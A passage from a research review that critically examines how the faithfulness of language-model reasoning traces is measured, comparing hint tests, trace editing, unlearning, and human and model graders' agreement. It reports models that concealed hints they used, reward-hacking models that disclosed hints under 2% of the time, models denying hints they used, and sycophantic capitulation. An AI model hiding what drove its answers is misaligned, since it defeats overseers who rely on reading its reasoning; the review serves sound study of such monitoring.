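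That kappa is low almost entirely because the judge was stricter. The panel method found disclosure in 883 traces where the judge did not, and the reverse happened only twice. Given how often each method found disclosure, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, then writes that its own careful analysis also leads to B. Young considers both readings defensible, but the judge's standard is closer to faithfulness. The model had chosen a different answer before it received the professor's suggestion, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful.

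The choice of classifier can also change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the panel and 74.8% under the judge, while Chen and colleagues reported 39%. Chen and colleagues also used different prompts and a different model version, so the three numbers do not estimate the same thing.

A switched answer is only fairly good evidence that the hint mattered. Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, and a few will land on the hinted option by chance. Repeated runs with and without the hint would show how often this happens.

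### Edits to the trace

The hint test checks for something missing from the trace. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the text in the trace affects the answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and split each trace into sentences, with an average of four per trace.

One can cut the trace after each sentence in turn and ask the model to answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not determine that answer.

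To add a mistake, the researchers had another model write a false version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the population that owns at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had clearly used the written numbers.

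How often the trace changed the model's answer varied widely between sets of questions. On algebra problems, the answer with the full trace differed from the answer without it more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two differed less than 10% of the time. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. A likely reason is that the larger model could already answer many of the questions without a trace.

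Paraphrasing the trace or replacing it with filler can test for more unusual failures. A model might hide information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the trace should make its answers worse. Or it might benefit only from the extra computation that a longer text allows, in which case a row of dots should help as much as the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found neither effect, but they tested a 2023 model with short traces, and their results may not hold for current reasoning models.

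An unchanged answer is hard to interpret in all of these tests. A model that notices the planted mistake and corrects it will keep its answer, and the test will count this as evidence that the trace didn't drive the answer, even though the model read the trace. A model may also settle on an answer early and then write down its real grounds for it. Lanham and colleagues accept that such after-the-fact reasoning can be faithful. They also acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of the model's process against which to check their tests.

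### Training a step out of the model

Deleting a fact from the trace leaves the model unchanged, so it may still recall the fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model itself in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

One test starts with questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. Researchers take one sentence of the trace and train the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, adjusting only a part of the network that seems to store facts. To check for side effects, they test whether the altered model still gives its old answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset and keeps roughly the same score on a general knowledge test. The experiments largely met both conditions. The researchers then ask the altered model the original question, with no trace. They repeat the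 process for every sentence, starting from the original model each time, and count the trace as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer.

Tutek and colleagues compared this with the added-mistake test on the same questions. The table shows how often each one changed the answer.

| Model and questions | Unlearning a step | Adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 39.58% | 16.15% |
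| LLaMA-8B, Sports | 29.31% | 29.89% |
| LLaMA-8B, StrategyQA (several facts) | 30.65% | 32.26% |
| Phi-3, StrategyQA | 22.22% | 49.74% |

On ARC-Challenge, the two tests must have disagreed on at least 23% of the traces, and kappa between them could be at most 0.45. The nearly equal rates on Sports don't show that the tests agreed there, because each could have picked out different traces. The last row shows that neither test is always more lenient.

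Part of the disagreement arises because the model sees the trace when it answers in the added-mistake test but not in the unlearning test. A model that relies on the facts in its trace internally, but never uses the written trace, would pass the unlearning test and fail the added-mistake test. Unlearning can therefore show that a trace states knowledge behind the answer, but not that writing the trace drove the answer. In the cases Tutek and colleagues studied, the model did not need the trace to reach its answer.

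### When two steps are each enough

Suppose someone asks a model whether 1,005 is prime. The trace says that the number ends in 5, so 5 divides it, and that its digits add up to 6, so 3 divides it. Either step is enough to conclude that 1,005 is not prime. Suppose also that we built this model and know how it decides. It leans towards "prime" at first, and each step adds the same weight on the other side. (In log-odds of "not prime", it starts at −2 and each step adds 4.)

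| Steps left in the trace | Probability of "not prime" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.8% | not prime |
| Only "ends in 5" | 88% | not prime |
| Only "digits add up to 6" | 88% | not prime |
| Neither | 12% | prime |

A model may use two reasoning steps even though deleting either one alone leaves its answer unchanged. Anyone who tests the reasoning by deleting one step at a time and counting changed answers will then wrongly conclude that neither step mattered.

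Recording probabilities helps, because each deletion lowers the probability of "not prime" by about 12 points. Deleting both steps together also reveals their effect. But a trace with ten steps has 1,023 combinations of deletions. A real model may also restore the deleted step, because the question shows that 1,005 ends in 5.

Unlearning one step at a time has the same weakness. Tutek and colleagues give three possible reasons for an unchanged answer: the unlearning missed the real reasoning, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the trace was unfaithful. They therefore call their rate a lower bound on faithfulness.

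The estimate is a lower bound only if every changed answer shows that a reasoning step mattered, which is not guaranteed. In one of the paper's examples, a step only states the model's answer, and unlearning that step made the answer less likely. That could easily happen even if none of the earlier reasoning had affected the answer.

### Does an undisclosed hint make a trace unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, from December 2025, argues that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any readable text must omit most of it, but the steps that appear may still have contributed to the answer.

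The paper first applies other tests to traces that had failed the hint test. In many settings, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer for more than 20% of these traces, and for Llama-3.2-3B the figure reached 60%. For that model, unlearning a step changed the answer in at least half of the eligible traces on every dataset and with every kind of hint.

The automated judge that decided which traces mentioned a hint was weak. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. On 100 cases, these figures fit 5 mentions found by both the judge and the person, 9 found only by the judge and 11 found only by the person, which gives a kappa of 0.22. The researchers repeated the analysis on traces that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions, so the weak judge probably doesn't explain them.

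The paper also samples many traces for each question and measures how often at least one of them mentions the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this share rose to nearly 90% for one model with 16 samples. The chance of at least one mention always rises with more samples, so random disclosure could produce this increase, although the paper says it would not and takes the increase as a sign that single traces are incomplete. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. A user normally sees one trace, so the rate for a single trace is the one that matters to them.

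The best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% when it sees the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. If researchers add the hint but keep the old trace, the probability is 30%. If they instead leave out the hint but paste in the trace the model wrote when it saw the hint, the probability is 60%. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the effect through the trace is 50. In the experiments with the professor's opinion, the effect through the trace was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, although the traces never mentioned the professor.

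This is good evidence that the traces affected the answers, but they could still mislead a reader. If the hint about Reno had made the model look for an argument for B, and the model had then chosen B because of that argument, the longitudes would have affected the answer. But a reader would still not learn that the model would have answered A without the hint.

The argument for calling such a trace unfaithful is that if a hint changed the answer, a trace that doesn't mention the hint omits a decisive cause. Some traces also make statements that are false regardless of the trace's length. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites models that said they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using them.

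Lack of space is a weak explanation for why traces fail to disclose hints. Young reports that the traces in which Chen and colleagues found no disclosure tended to be longer than the others. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward. These models disclosed the hints less than 2% of the time, so anyone reading traces to catch this behaviour would miss nearly all of it.

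Both sides are partly right. A failed hint test shows that the trace omits something that changed the answer, but not that the written steps were irrelevant. The omission is a serious fault if the reader needed to know what was left out. Calling the result "undisclosed influence" would avoid much of the dispute.

### Do the tests recognise a faithful trace?

Researchers could check these tests if they knew how a model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to arrange this by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs, mostly by stating them in the prompt. One copy might believe that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy, so a good test should give it a higher score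 for that copy.

Choosing at random would pick the faithful explanation half the time, and no test did significantly better than that for both models on all four tasks. The paraphrase test came closest, beating chance significantly in five of the eight model-task combinations, but it was right only 51% to 61% of the time. On simple facts, the filler test was right 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other.

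These scores depend on measuring changes in probability. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, most scores fell below 10%. The scoring counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result. The low scores therefore mainly show that such tests are too coarse to separate the explanations, as in the example of 1,005, rather than that they perform far worse than chance.

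The models' beliefs were also less certain than the design assumes. The researchers checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On the task about capital cities, this was true of fewer than half the pairs, so the edits may have caused the poor scores there.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a different design. Each of seven models solved mathematics problems in one condition and, in the other, received the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. The researchers kept only correct solutions, so both kinds of trace ended in the same answer, and they removed the instruction before the analysis. Classifiers using the models' internal activations distinguished the two kinds in all seven models, though least well in models trained to imitate a reasoning model.

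Here the researchers know what they told the model, but that doesn't fully establish what it did. The model may work through the problem properly even after being given the answer, or it may know the answer immediately without being told and write the solution afterwards.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compare tests without claiming to know how the model actually reached its answers. They train a model to score well on one test and check whether its scores on the others improve, as they generally should if all the tests measure the same property. Training on one of the trace-editing tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests more consistently, in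 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25.

The tests therefore overlap but are not interchangeable. Sun and colleagues also examined how the traces had changed. When training on one editing test improved results on the others, the usual reason was that the reasoning matched the final answer better. A reader can check this match, called trace-answer consistency, without running an experiment.

### What could serve as an answer key for graders?

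Graders' labels can be compared with the results of an intervention test, as long as the label names the effect that the test measured. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same issue for experiments on models' internal components. If behaviour changes when a component is changed, that supports the claim that the intervention has that effect under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the component is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will occur elsewhere.

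Suppose a model chooses B in 18 of 20 runs with a hint and in 3 of 20 without it. The hint clearly makes B more likely. A researcher can then take the hinted runs where the model chooses B and label the traces that don't mention the hint "influenced by the hint, not disclosed". That label will be correct for most of these traces but wrong for a few, because the model sometimes chooses B even without the hint. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish the average effect of an intervention from what would have happened in one particular case, which needs stronger evidence.

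A key with only the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" would be much harder to defend. On ARC-Challenge, nearly a quarter of LLaMA-8B's traces, at a minimum, would change labels depending on whether the researchers tested them by unlearning or by adding mistakes. A grader could make the same judgments and score well against the key from one test but badly against the key from the other. A trace that passed both tests could still omit an influence that nobody had thought to vary.

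## What have graders agreed on when asked whether a trace is faithful?

*FaithCoT-Bench* uses human labels, rather than experiments on the model, to decide which traces are faithful. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled 1,183 traces that four models wrote for questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. They called about a third of the traces unfaithful. Their final Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject, and the paper presents this as proof that the labels are trustworthy. The studies described earlier found values from 0.46 to 0.82 when people graded whether a model's steps were sound. At face value, the figures mean that people agree more about what happened inside a model than about whether its steps are sound.

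### Agreement after discussion

The experts worked in three rounds. In the first, each of them labelled every trace alone and recorded how confident they were. If they judged a trace unfaithful, they also named the reason and the steps responsible. In the second, they discussed the traces on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and tried to persuade each other. These discussions also produced a more detailed list of the signs of unfaithfulness. In the third, they checked each other's labels against that list, revisited the remaining disagreements, and discarded the traces they still couldn't agree on.

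The paper gives no kappa for the first round, the only one that could show how well two people agree when they work independently. The published values are for the labels near the end of the process. The team presumably calculated them before settling the last few disputes, because kappa would have been 1 if the experts already agreed on every trace they kept.

The later rounds can raise kappa substantially. Suppose two graders label 1,000 traces and each calls a third of them unfaithful. They agree on 800, which gives a kappa of 0.55. They then settle 150 of their 200 disagreements, discard 30 and leave 20 unresolved. They now agree on 950 of the remaining 970 traces, and kappa is 0.95. Kappa would be about the same if they had settled the 150 by tossing a coin, or if one grader had always given in to the other.

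Discussion may still have improved the labels, but to measure the finished procedure's reliability, two new experts would have to apply the final list of signs without consulting each other or the original pair.

The number of discarded traces would also help. Four models answering 378 questions could have produced 1,512 traces, 329 more than the experts' final labels cover. The paper doesn't report how many of those 329 were unusable from the start and how many the experts gave up on.

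### What the label records

The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning path, so there is "no direct ground truth" for faithfulness. Its formal definition of the task treats a detector as a function of only the question and the trace, so a detector would have to give both traces in the Reno example the same label, although only one of them is faithful.

The experts could not see how the model reached its answer, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the trace. They attributed 57.71% of the unfaithful traces to "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The signs include skipped steps, unexplained reversals and irrelevant justifications, which are mostly failures of soundness.

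They attributed another 41.66% to post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then constructs a justification. This is a claim about the order of events inside the model, but the experts had to infer it from the text too. The most common sign was that a trace focused on the chosen option and neglected the others. A model that was rationalising might write this way, but so might one that worked through the right option properly without discussing the rest. The sign would also miss a model that rationalised skilfully, because its trace would discuss every option.

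One of the paper's examples is a question about what the word "coma" originally stood for. Two of the three options say "Cessation Of Motor Activity", and option B says that the word didn't stand for anything. The model writes that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, that English adopted it with its meaning unchanged, and that it therefore never stood for that phrase or any other. It correctly answers B. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, and they marked steps 5 to 7, from the adoption into English to the choice of B.

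These steps do not seem to overturn anything. A word that descends from Greek is not an English acronym, so the conclusion follows. The experts may have taken "stand for" to mean "mean", in which case the trace first gives the word a meaning and then denies that it had one. In both readings, the dispute is about the logic of the text. The model may have worked out the answer from the Greek, or it may have recognised a familiar myth and added the Greek afterwards, and the trace would be the same either way. Someone could test this by changing the etymology in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

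In its defence, the team argues that unfaithfulness often leaves visible traces, but the two works it cites offer little support. One is an article called *Faith and Faithfulness* from the journal *Faith and Philosophy*, and the other is by Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all.

The idea is still reasonable in some cases. In another of the paper's examples, a model has to complete the name of a New Yorker called "Bernie" who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. It correctly chooses Goetz, the surname of a man who shot four people on the subway in 1984, but justifies the choice with an invented subway incident between two other people. A false story is unlikely to have led the model to the right name, so the model probably recognised the name first. The text therefore contains real evidence of unfaithfulness, although the experts wrote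 down a different reason, that the trace never justified its final choice.

Visible flaws can therefore be evidence that a trace is unfaithful, but the experts had little evidence for the two thirds of traces they called faithful except the absence of flaws.

The experts were told that a trace could contain errors and still be faithful, and they labeled 189 traces with wrong answers as faithful. Still, they called 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. The paper suggests that models make up plausible explanations when they lack the relevant knowledge, which would produce this difference. The difference would also arise if wrong answers tended to come with gaps in the text and the experts read those gaps as signs of unfaithfulness.

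The team plans to examine the model's internal computations to test whether the signs match its actual decision process. Until someone runs that test, the labels are best treated as a careful record of suspicious features.

### Why model judges match the labels better than experiments do

The team used the experts' labels to score eleven automatic methods of detecting unfaithful traces. Five are intervention tests, such as adding a mistake to the trace. Two are model judges that read the question, the trace and the answer; one looks for errors in individual steps, and the other decides whether the whole trace reflects the model's reasoning.

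Each cell below gives the better judge's F1 score, then the best intervention test's. F1 combines the share of a method's flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful traces it flags. A perfect method would score 100.

| Questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.7 / 52.6 | 64.6 / 49.1 | 71.2 / 45.6 | 54.7 / 43.8 |
| Common misconceptions | 69.7 / 60.7 | 76.1 / 47.5 | 53.4 / 45.5 | 50.9 / 46.9 |
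| Algebra | 70.3 / 66.7 | 73.3 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 44.4 | 41.6 / 40.0 |
| Biomedicine | 79.2 / 51.6 | 69.2 / 53.8 | 50.6 / 40.0 | 42.5 / 66.7 |

The judge wins in 15 of the 16 cells, although it is the better of only two methods and its rival is the best of five. The exception may rest on very few traces, since the accuracies listed for all five tests in that cell are multiples of one fourteenth. Kappa gives a similar picture on the logic questions. Between the whole-trace judge and the experts it ranges from 0.30 to 0.59, and for the best intervention test on each model it ranges from 0.12 to 0.30. (The paper also lists kappas for this judge on algebra, but one of them is 0.46 at an accuracy of 63%, where two-label data cannot give a kappa above 0.35.)

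The paper concludes that model judges are effective at detecting subtle unfaithfulness. That is true if the experts' labels are right, but the table could look the same for other reasons.

The intervention tests may simply be poor, as Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest, in which case they would match even perfect labels badly. The team notes that the tests work only when they change a step the answer depends on. Its version of the paraphrase test also allowed rewordings that distort or invert the meaning, so an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than in the original test.

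The labels may also reflect the text of the traces rather than the model's internal process. The experts and the judges read the same traces, and the paper's evaluation prompt lists much the same signs of unfaithfulness as the experts' instruction sheet. If these signs had no connection with the internal process, the judges would still agree with the experts, but even a perfect intervention test would match the experts' labels no better than chance.

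One result suggests some connection. On LLaMA's algebra traces, the added-mistake test agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.54, apparently over 76 traces. That is too high to be a coincidence, and the experts probably weren't responding only to style. One would also expect a link in algebra, since each step usually feeds into the next. But on Qwen's algebra traces, the same test reached a kappa of only 0.11.

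Both explanations probably contribute, but the table cannot show how much each matters, because every score in it was calculated as if the labels were correct. The judge that assessed the whole trace beat the one that looked for faulty steps in 14 of the 16 cells. The team takes this as evidence that unfaithfulness differs from error. That is a fair conclusion about the experts' labels, but the whole-trace judge may also have done better just because its instructions were closer to the experts'.

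The team also concludes from the lower scores on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. Some of that drop comes from prevalence, because F1 tends to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer, even if the detector is just as good. On algebra, random guessing scores 37 and 41 on the two small models but only 10 and 14 on the other two.

### Agreement on consistency and on sycophancy

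Other studies have obtained similar kappas without any discussion between graders, but on questions that are easier to answer from the text.

Zhao and colleagues had eight people grade 600 responses that two models gave to questions about images, with three working independently on each response. The graders judged whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the model's reasoning. In one mismatch, a model counts the curtains in a room and concludes that there is one, but picks the option "two".

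All three graders agreed on 554 of the 600 responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.879 and an average pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.882. The researchers had started the model's reasoning with a misleading sentence in a third of the responses, and with a misleading sentence followed by "but I think" in another third. Agreement was lowest in this last group, at 0.819, compared with 0.903 for ordinary prompts, probably because a model that changes its conclusion leaves graders with two to choose between.

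These kappas are better evidence of accuracy than those in *FaithCoT-Bench*, because the graders could see everything they needed. The graders marked about 29% of the responses as inconsistent, but the labels don't show whether the other 71% were faithful.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, asked graders a question closer to cause and effect. They studied sycophancy, which here means that a model gives in when a user asserts a wrong answer to a question about an image. Three of the authors independently judged, for each of 200 responses, whether the model's answer had given in to the user and whether its reasoning had. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 for both labels.

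The graders had an advantage over the experts in *FaithCoT-Bench* because they could see the result of an intervention. They saw the model's traces and answers from before and after the user made a claim, side by side, so they could tell what the claim had changed.

Even so, the kappa for reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because when a model gave in, it nearly always did so in both its reasoning and its answer. The study's automated judges gave the reasoning and the answer different labels in only about 1% to 5% of the responses to a single message, depending on the model. A grader who ignored the reasoning and copied the answer's label would have produced almost the same results.

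Agreement was far lower when the graders had to say where the reasoning first went wrong. They could choose the model's reading of the image, its derivation, an expression of doubt, its acknowledgement of the user's belief, or the final answer. Pairwise kappa was between 0.35 and 0.46, and each pair of graders chose the same category for only 55% to 62% of the traces that both had called sycophantic. Islam and colleagues treat these labels as exploratory. The graders could evidently recognize a sycophantic trace, but they often disagreed about how the sycophancy arose, which is closer to what a faithfulness label is supposed to capture.

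The same study also tested directly whether the sycophantic reasoning caused the model's answer. The researchers replaced that reasoning with the model's earlier, correct trace, left the user's claim in place, and let the model answer again. On mathematical problems, 79.2% of the wrong answers became correct, compared with 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. The experiment covered three models and only the questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure. Within those limits, the written reasoning affected the answer much more in mathematics than in pathology, although graders would describe both sets of traces as sycophantic.

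### How a validated judge inherits the graders' mistakes

Zhao and colleagues used their human labels to check a model judge, Qwen3-32B, which graded the rest of their responses. The judge agreed with the majority of the graders on 91.8% of the 600 responses, for a kappa of 0.813. It marked 41 responses as inconsistent that most graders had accepted, and accepted only 8 that most graders had marked as inconsistent, so the study's consistency rates are probably slightly too low.

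The table of matches and mismatches reveals this bias, but the kappa of 0.813 doesn't. Comparing several judges might not have revealed it either. Qwen3-32B and two other models agreed with one another at Fleiss' kappas of 0.81 to 0.88 on the five main sets of questions, and they would have done so even if all three were too strict.

A bias that human graders and a judge share is harder to find, because comparing their grades doesn't reveal it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful. Human graders look for visible gaps and flag 150 traces, of which only 80 are unfaithful. A judge that also looks for gaps flags 135 of the same 150 traces and 15 others, so its kappa with the graders is 0.88. A perfect judge, which flags exactly the 200 unfaithful traces, has a kappa of 0.34 with the same graders.

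A team that used kappa to choose between the two judges would reject the perfect one. Rewriting a judge's prompt until its verdicts match the human labels, or training a judge on those labels, also favors agreement with the graders over accuracy. This risk is small when graders only have to compare "one curtain" with "two", but much larger when they judge faithfulness.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) relied on a judge at almost every step of a longer process. They studied models that drive a car from camera images. Such a model describes the scene, justifies a decision, names a manoeuvre and then plots a path. The researchers wanted to reward models whose stages fit together, and they used this consistency as a practical substitute for faithfulness. Four people independently graded five links between the stages in 100 traces,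 and the team compared these labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

| Link | Two people, mean κ | Gemini and one person, mean κ | Gemini and the majority, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image to scene description | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.683 |
| Scene to justification | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.523 |
| Justification to manoeuvre | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
| Manoeuvre to path | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.734 |
| Justification to path | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.740 |

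The paper's main text gives Gemini's agreement with the majority as 0.385 to 0.720, but the table shows that this range is its average agreement with individual graders. Its agreement with the majority is higher, partly because a majority label is less noisy than one person's. The team also left out the 5 to 10 traces per link on which the four graders split evenly, which are likely the hardest.

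Gemini agreed with a person about as well as another person did on four of the links, but clearly worse on the link from scene to justification. The paper plays this down by pointing out that Gemini's kappa with the majority on that link, 0.523, is almost the same as the average between two people, 0.526. But these two figures are not comparable. On every other link, Gemini's kappa with the majority is at least 0.13 higher than the average between two people.

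Gemini then labelled 40,000 traces, and the team used them to train a smaller critic model called Pinocchio. The critic matched 87% of held-out labels when consistent and inconsistent links were given equal weight, but those labels came from the same Gemini-labelled collection. The team then used the critic's verdicts as part of the reward for training a driving model. On German roads, Gemini graded all five links as consistent in 61.4% of the new model's traces, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its path.

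The only human evidence for this chain is the 100 traces at the start. The improvement may be real, but the driving model learned from a critic that had learned from Gemini, so part of the gain could come from producing traces that Gemini would rate highly. The critic was also least accurate on the first two links in the table, and a rival training method produced more consistent traces on those two. Foutter and colleagues suggest that the critic's limitations carried over into the reward.

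They also acknowledge that a consistent trace need not be faithful. To test cause and effect more directly, they used an image model to insert hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes and checked whether both the reasoning and the path changed in response. Both changed in 7.6% of the scenes with their model, which they describe as 1.6 times the rate of a leading driving model. This amounts to five scenes compared with three. Gemini was again the judge.

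## Do graders' shared readings match what the model used?

To test whether people who agree about a trace are also right, researchers need to ask a causal question that an experiment on the model can also answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed people the beginning of a trace and asked which of four sentences, if deleted, would change what the model wrote at a later point.

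### An answer key made by deleting sentences

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had both solved 15 grade-school word problems correctly. The researchers picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or lower meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or higher meant that it did not. The researchers excluded the cases in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written the deleted sentence again.

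Each question listed one sentence the target depended on and three it did not. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of what the model wrote after the deletion.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the options:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
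- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model writes "So first, maybe I should find ..." instead of the target sentence. B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions the distance, but the model can also read the distance in the problem, so it writes much the same sentence without B.

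### Many readers chose the same wrong sentence

Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions, with bonuses for the highest scorers. Their mean accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

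The participants were not simply guessing, because their choices had too much in common. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, which 80 people guessing at random would almost never do. That option was correct on 40% of the 25 questions. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives that percentage.)

The most popular option was correct on 20 of all 50 questions, the same 40% rate as on the 25 high-agreement questions. Random guessing would get 20 or more out of 50 right only about 1% of the time, so the majority's reading contained some information about the model. The 10 correct answers on the high-agreement questions could still be luck when considered separately.

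Accuracy was 37.8% on the DeepSeek-R1 questions but only 20.9% on the Qwen3 questions, which is worse than guessing. Readers can reliably score below chance only if something in the text leads many of them to the same wrong options, as with the graders in the constructed case who went by how coherent a trace looked. It is less clear that R1's traces are easier to read in general, because another set of questions might produce a different gap. The averages imply that there were 24 questions from R1 and 26 from Qwen3, and the statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions.

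Levy and colleagues report no kappa, and their consensus figures don't imply a high one. If half the participants choose one option and the rest divide evenly among the other three, two participants picked at random will agree 33% of the time, and kappa is only 0.11. For a kappa of 0.8, about 92% would have to choose the same option on every question. With 80 participants, even a modest shared tendency is easy to distinguish from chance. The study is therefore good evidence that readers can share a wrong interpretation, but it doesn't show graders reaching a kappa of 0.8 and being wrong.

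### What the deletion key measures

The paper concludes that there is a "profound disconnect" between how people read these traces and how the models use them. That conclusion is too strong, because the key records something narrower than how a model uses a sentence.

One limitation is that the researchers compared only the next sentence. In one of the published questions, a computer restarts partway through a download, and in the target sentence the model asks whether the user loses all her progress. Most participants thought this depended on an earlier sentence about starting the download again. According to the key, it depended on "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model wrote much the same thing, "Let me break it down step by step." It may have asked about the lost progress a few sentences later, but the target would still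 count as changed in the key.

Some of the effects look stylistic. In a question about discounted glasses, the model calculates a total of $64 and then writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants attributed this to the step that worked out the discounted price. According to the key, it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total, perhaps because a casual opening makes casual second thoughts more likely. The effect is real and few readers would guess it, but someone who missed it could still understand how the model calculated $64.

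The models also always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). This removes random variation, but it can turn a tiny change in probability into a different sentence. If "Each" has a 36% probability of starting a sentence and "So" has 35%, a deletion that lowers "Each" by one point and raises "So" by one point changes the output. Another deletion might cut the probability of "Each" from 90% to 60% and leave the output the same. The key would record a dependence only in the first case, although the second deletion had a larger effect on the probabilities.

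The key also doesn't show what produced the final answer. The problems were easy for both models, which might have reached the right total without most of these sentences. The questions covered only the first 20 or so sentences of each trace, where models do much of their restating and planning. The researchers also chose the questions partly to balance the models, the problems and the position of the correct option. The 29% therefore doesn't estimate how well people understand reasoning traces in general.

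Readers made some avoidable mistakes. One target says that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20. Most participants chose an early sentence that says Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the trace repeats that fact immediately before the target, so deleting the earlier copy was unlikely to matter. In the download question, the hint closely resembled the correct option. Participants received no feedback during the test, so the study doesn't show whether people could learn to spot such patterns. The paper's suggestion that the gap is "architectural" rather than educational goes beyond this evidence.

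Despite these limitations, agreement on this task was far above chance, but accuracy was low. Anyone who cites agreement as evidence that readers have identified what influenced a model needs another reason to think their shared reading is correct.

### Ratings of support and the effect of unlearning

In their unlearning test, Tutek and colleagues train a step's content out of the model. They also asked fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with language processing, to rate how strongly highlighted steps supported the model's answer. The volunteers rated 100 steps from two Llama models on a five-point scale. The researchers compared each rating with how far unlearning the step had lowered the probability of that answer.

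The correlation was 0.15, and it rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose unlearning had made the answer *more* likely. They conclude that people do not find the most influential steps plausible, but a low correlation doesn't establish this. The correlation would also have been low if readers had rated nearly every step as fully supportive, including all the influential ones.

The readers rated support, which is close to soundness and plausibility, and did not have to say which steps the model had relied on. A reader could correctly rate a step as strong support even though the model would have given the same answer without knowing the step's content. The low correlation is good evidence that support and influence are different properties, but it does not test whether people can recognise influence.

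The study also can't show whether readers distinguish steps that matter from steps that don't, which is probably what most users of a trace want to know, because the sample contained no steps with an effect close to zero. Unlearning a step lowered the answer's probability by more than 50 percentage points for 60 of the 100 steps and by 25 to 50 points for another 20. For the remaining 20, it raised the probability by at least 25 points.

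### How noisy ratings weaken a correlation

Only one person rated each step, so nobody can calculate how far the readers agreed. This matters because noise in the ratings makes a correlation look weaker than it is. This effect is called attenuation, and the √κ rule described it earlier for yes-or-no labels.

For ratings on a scale, the rule is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

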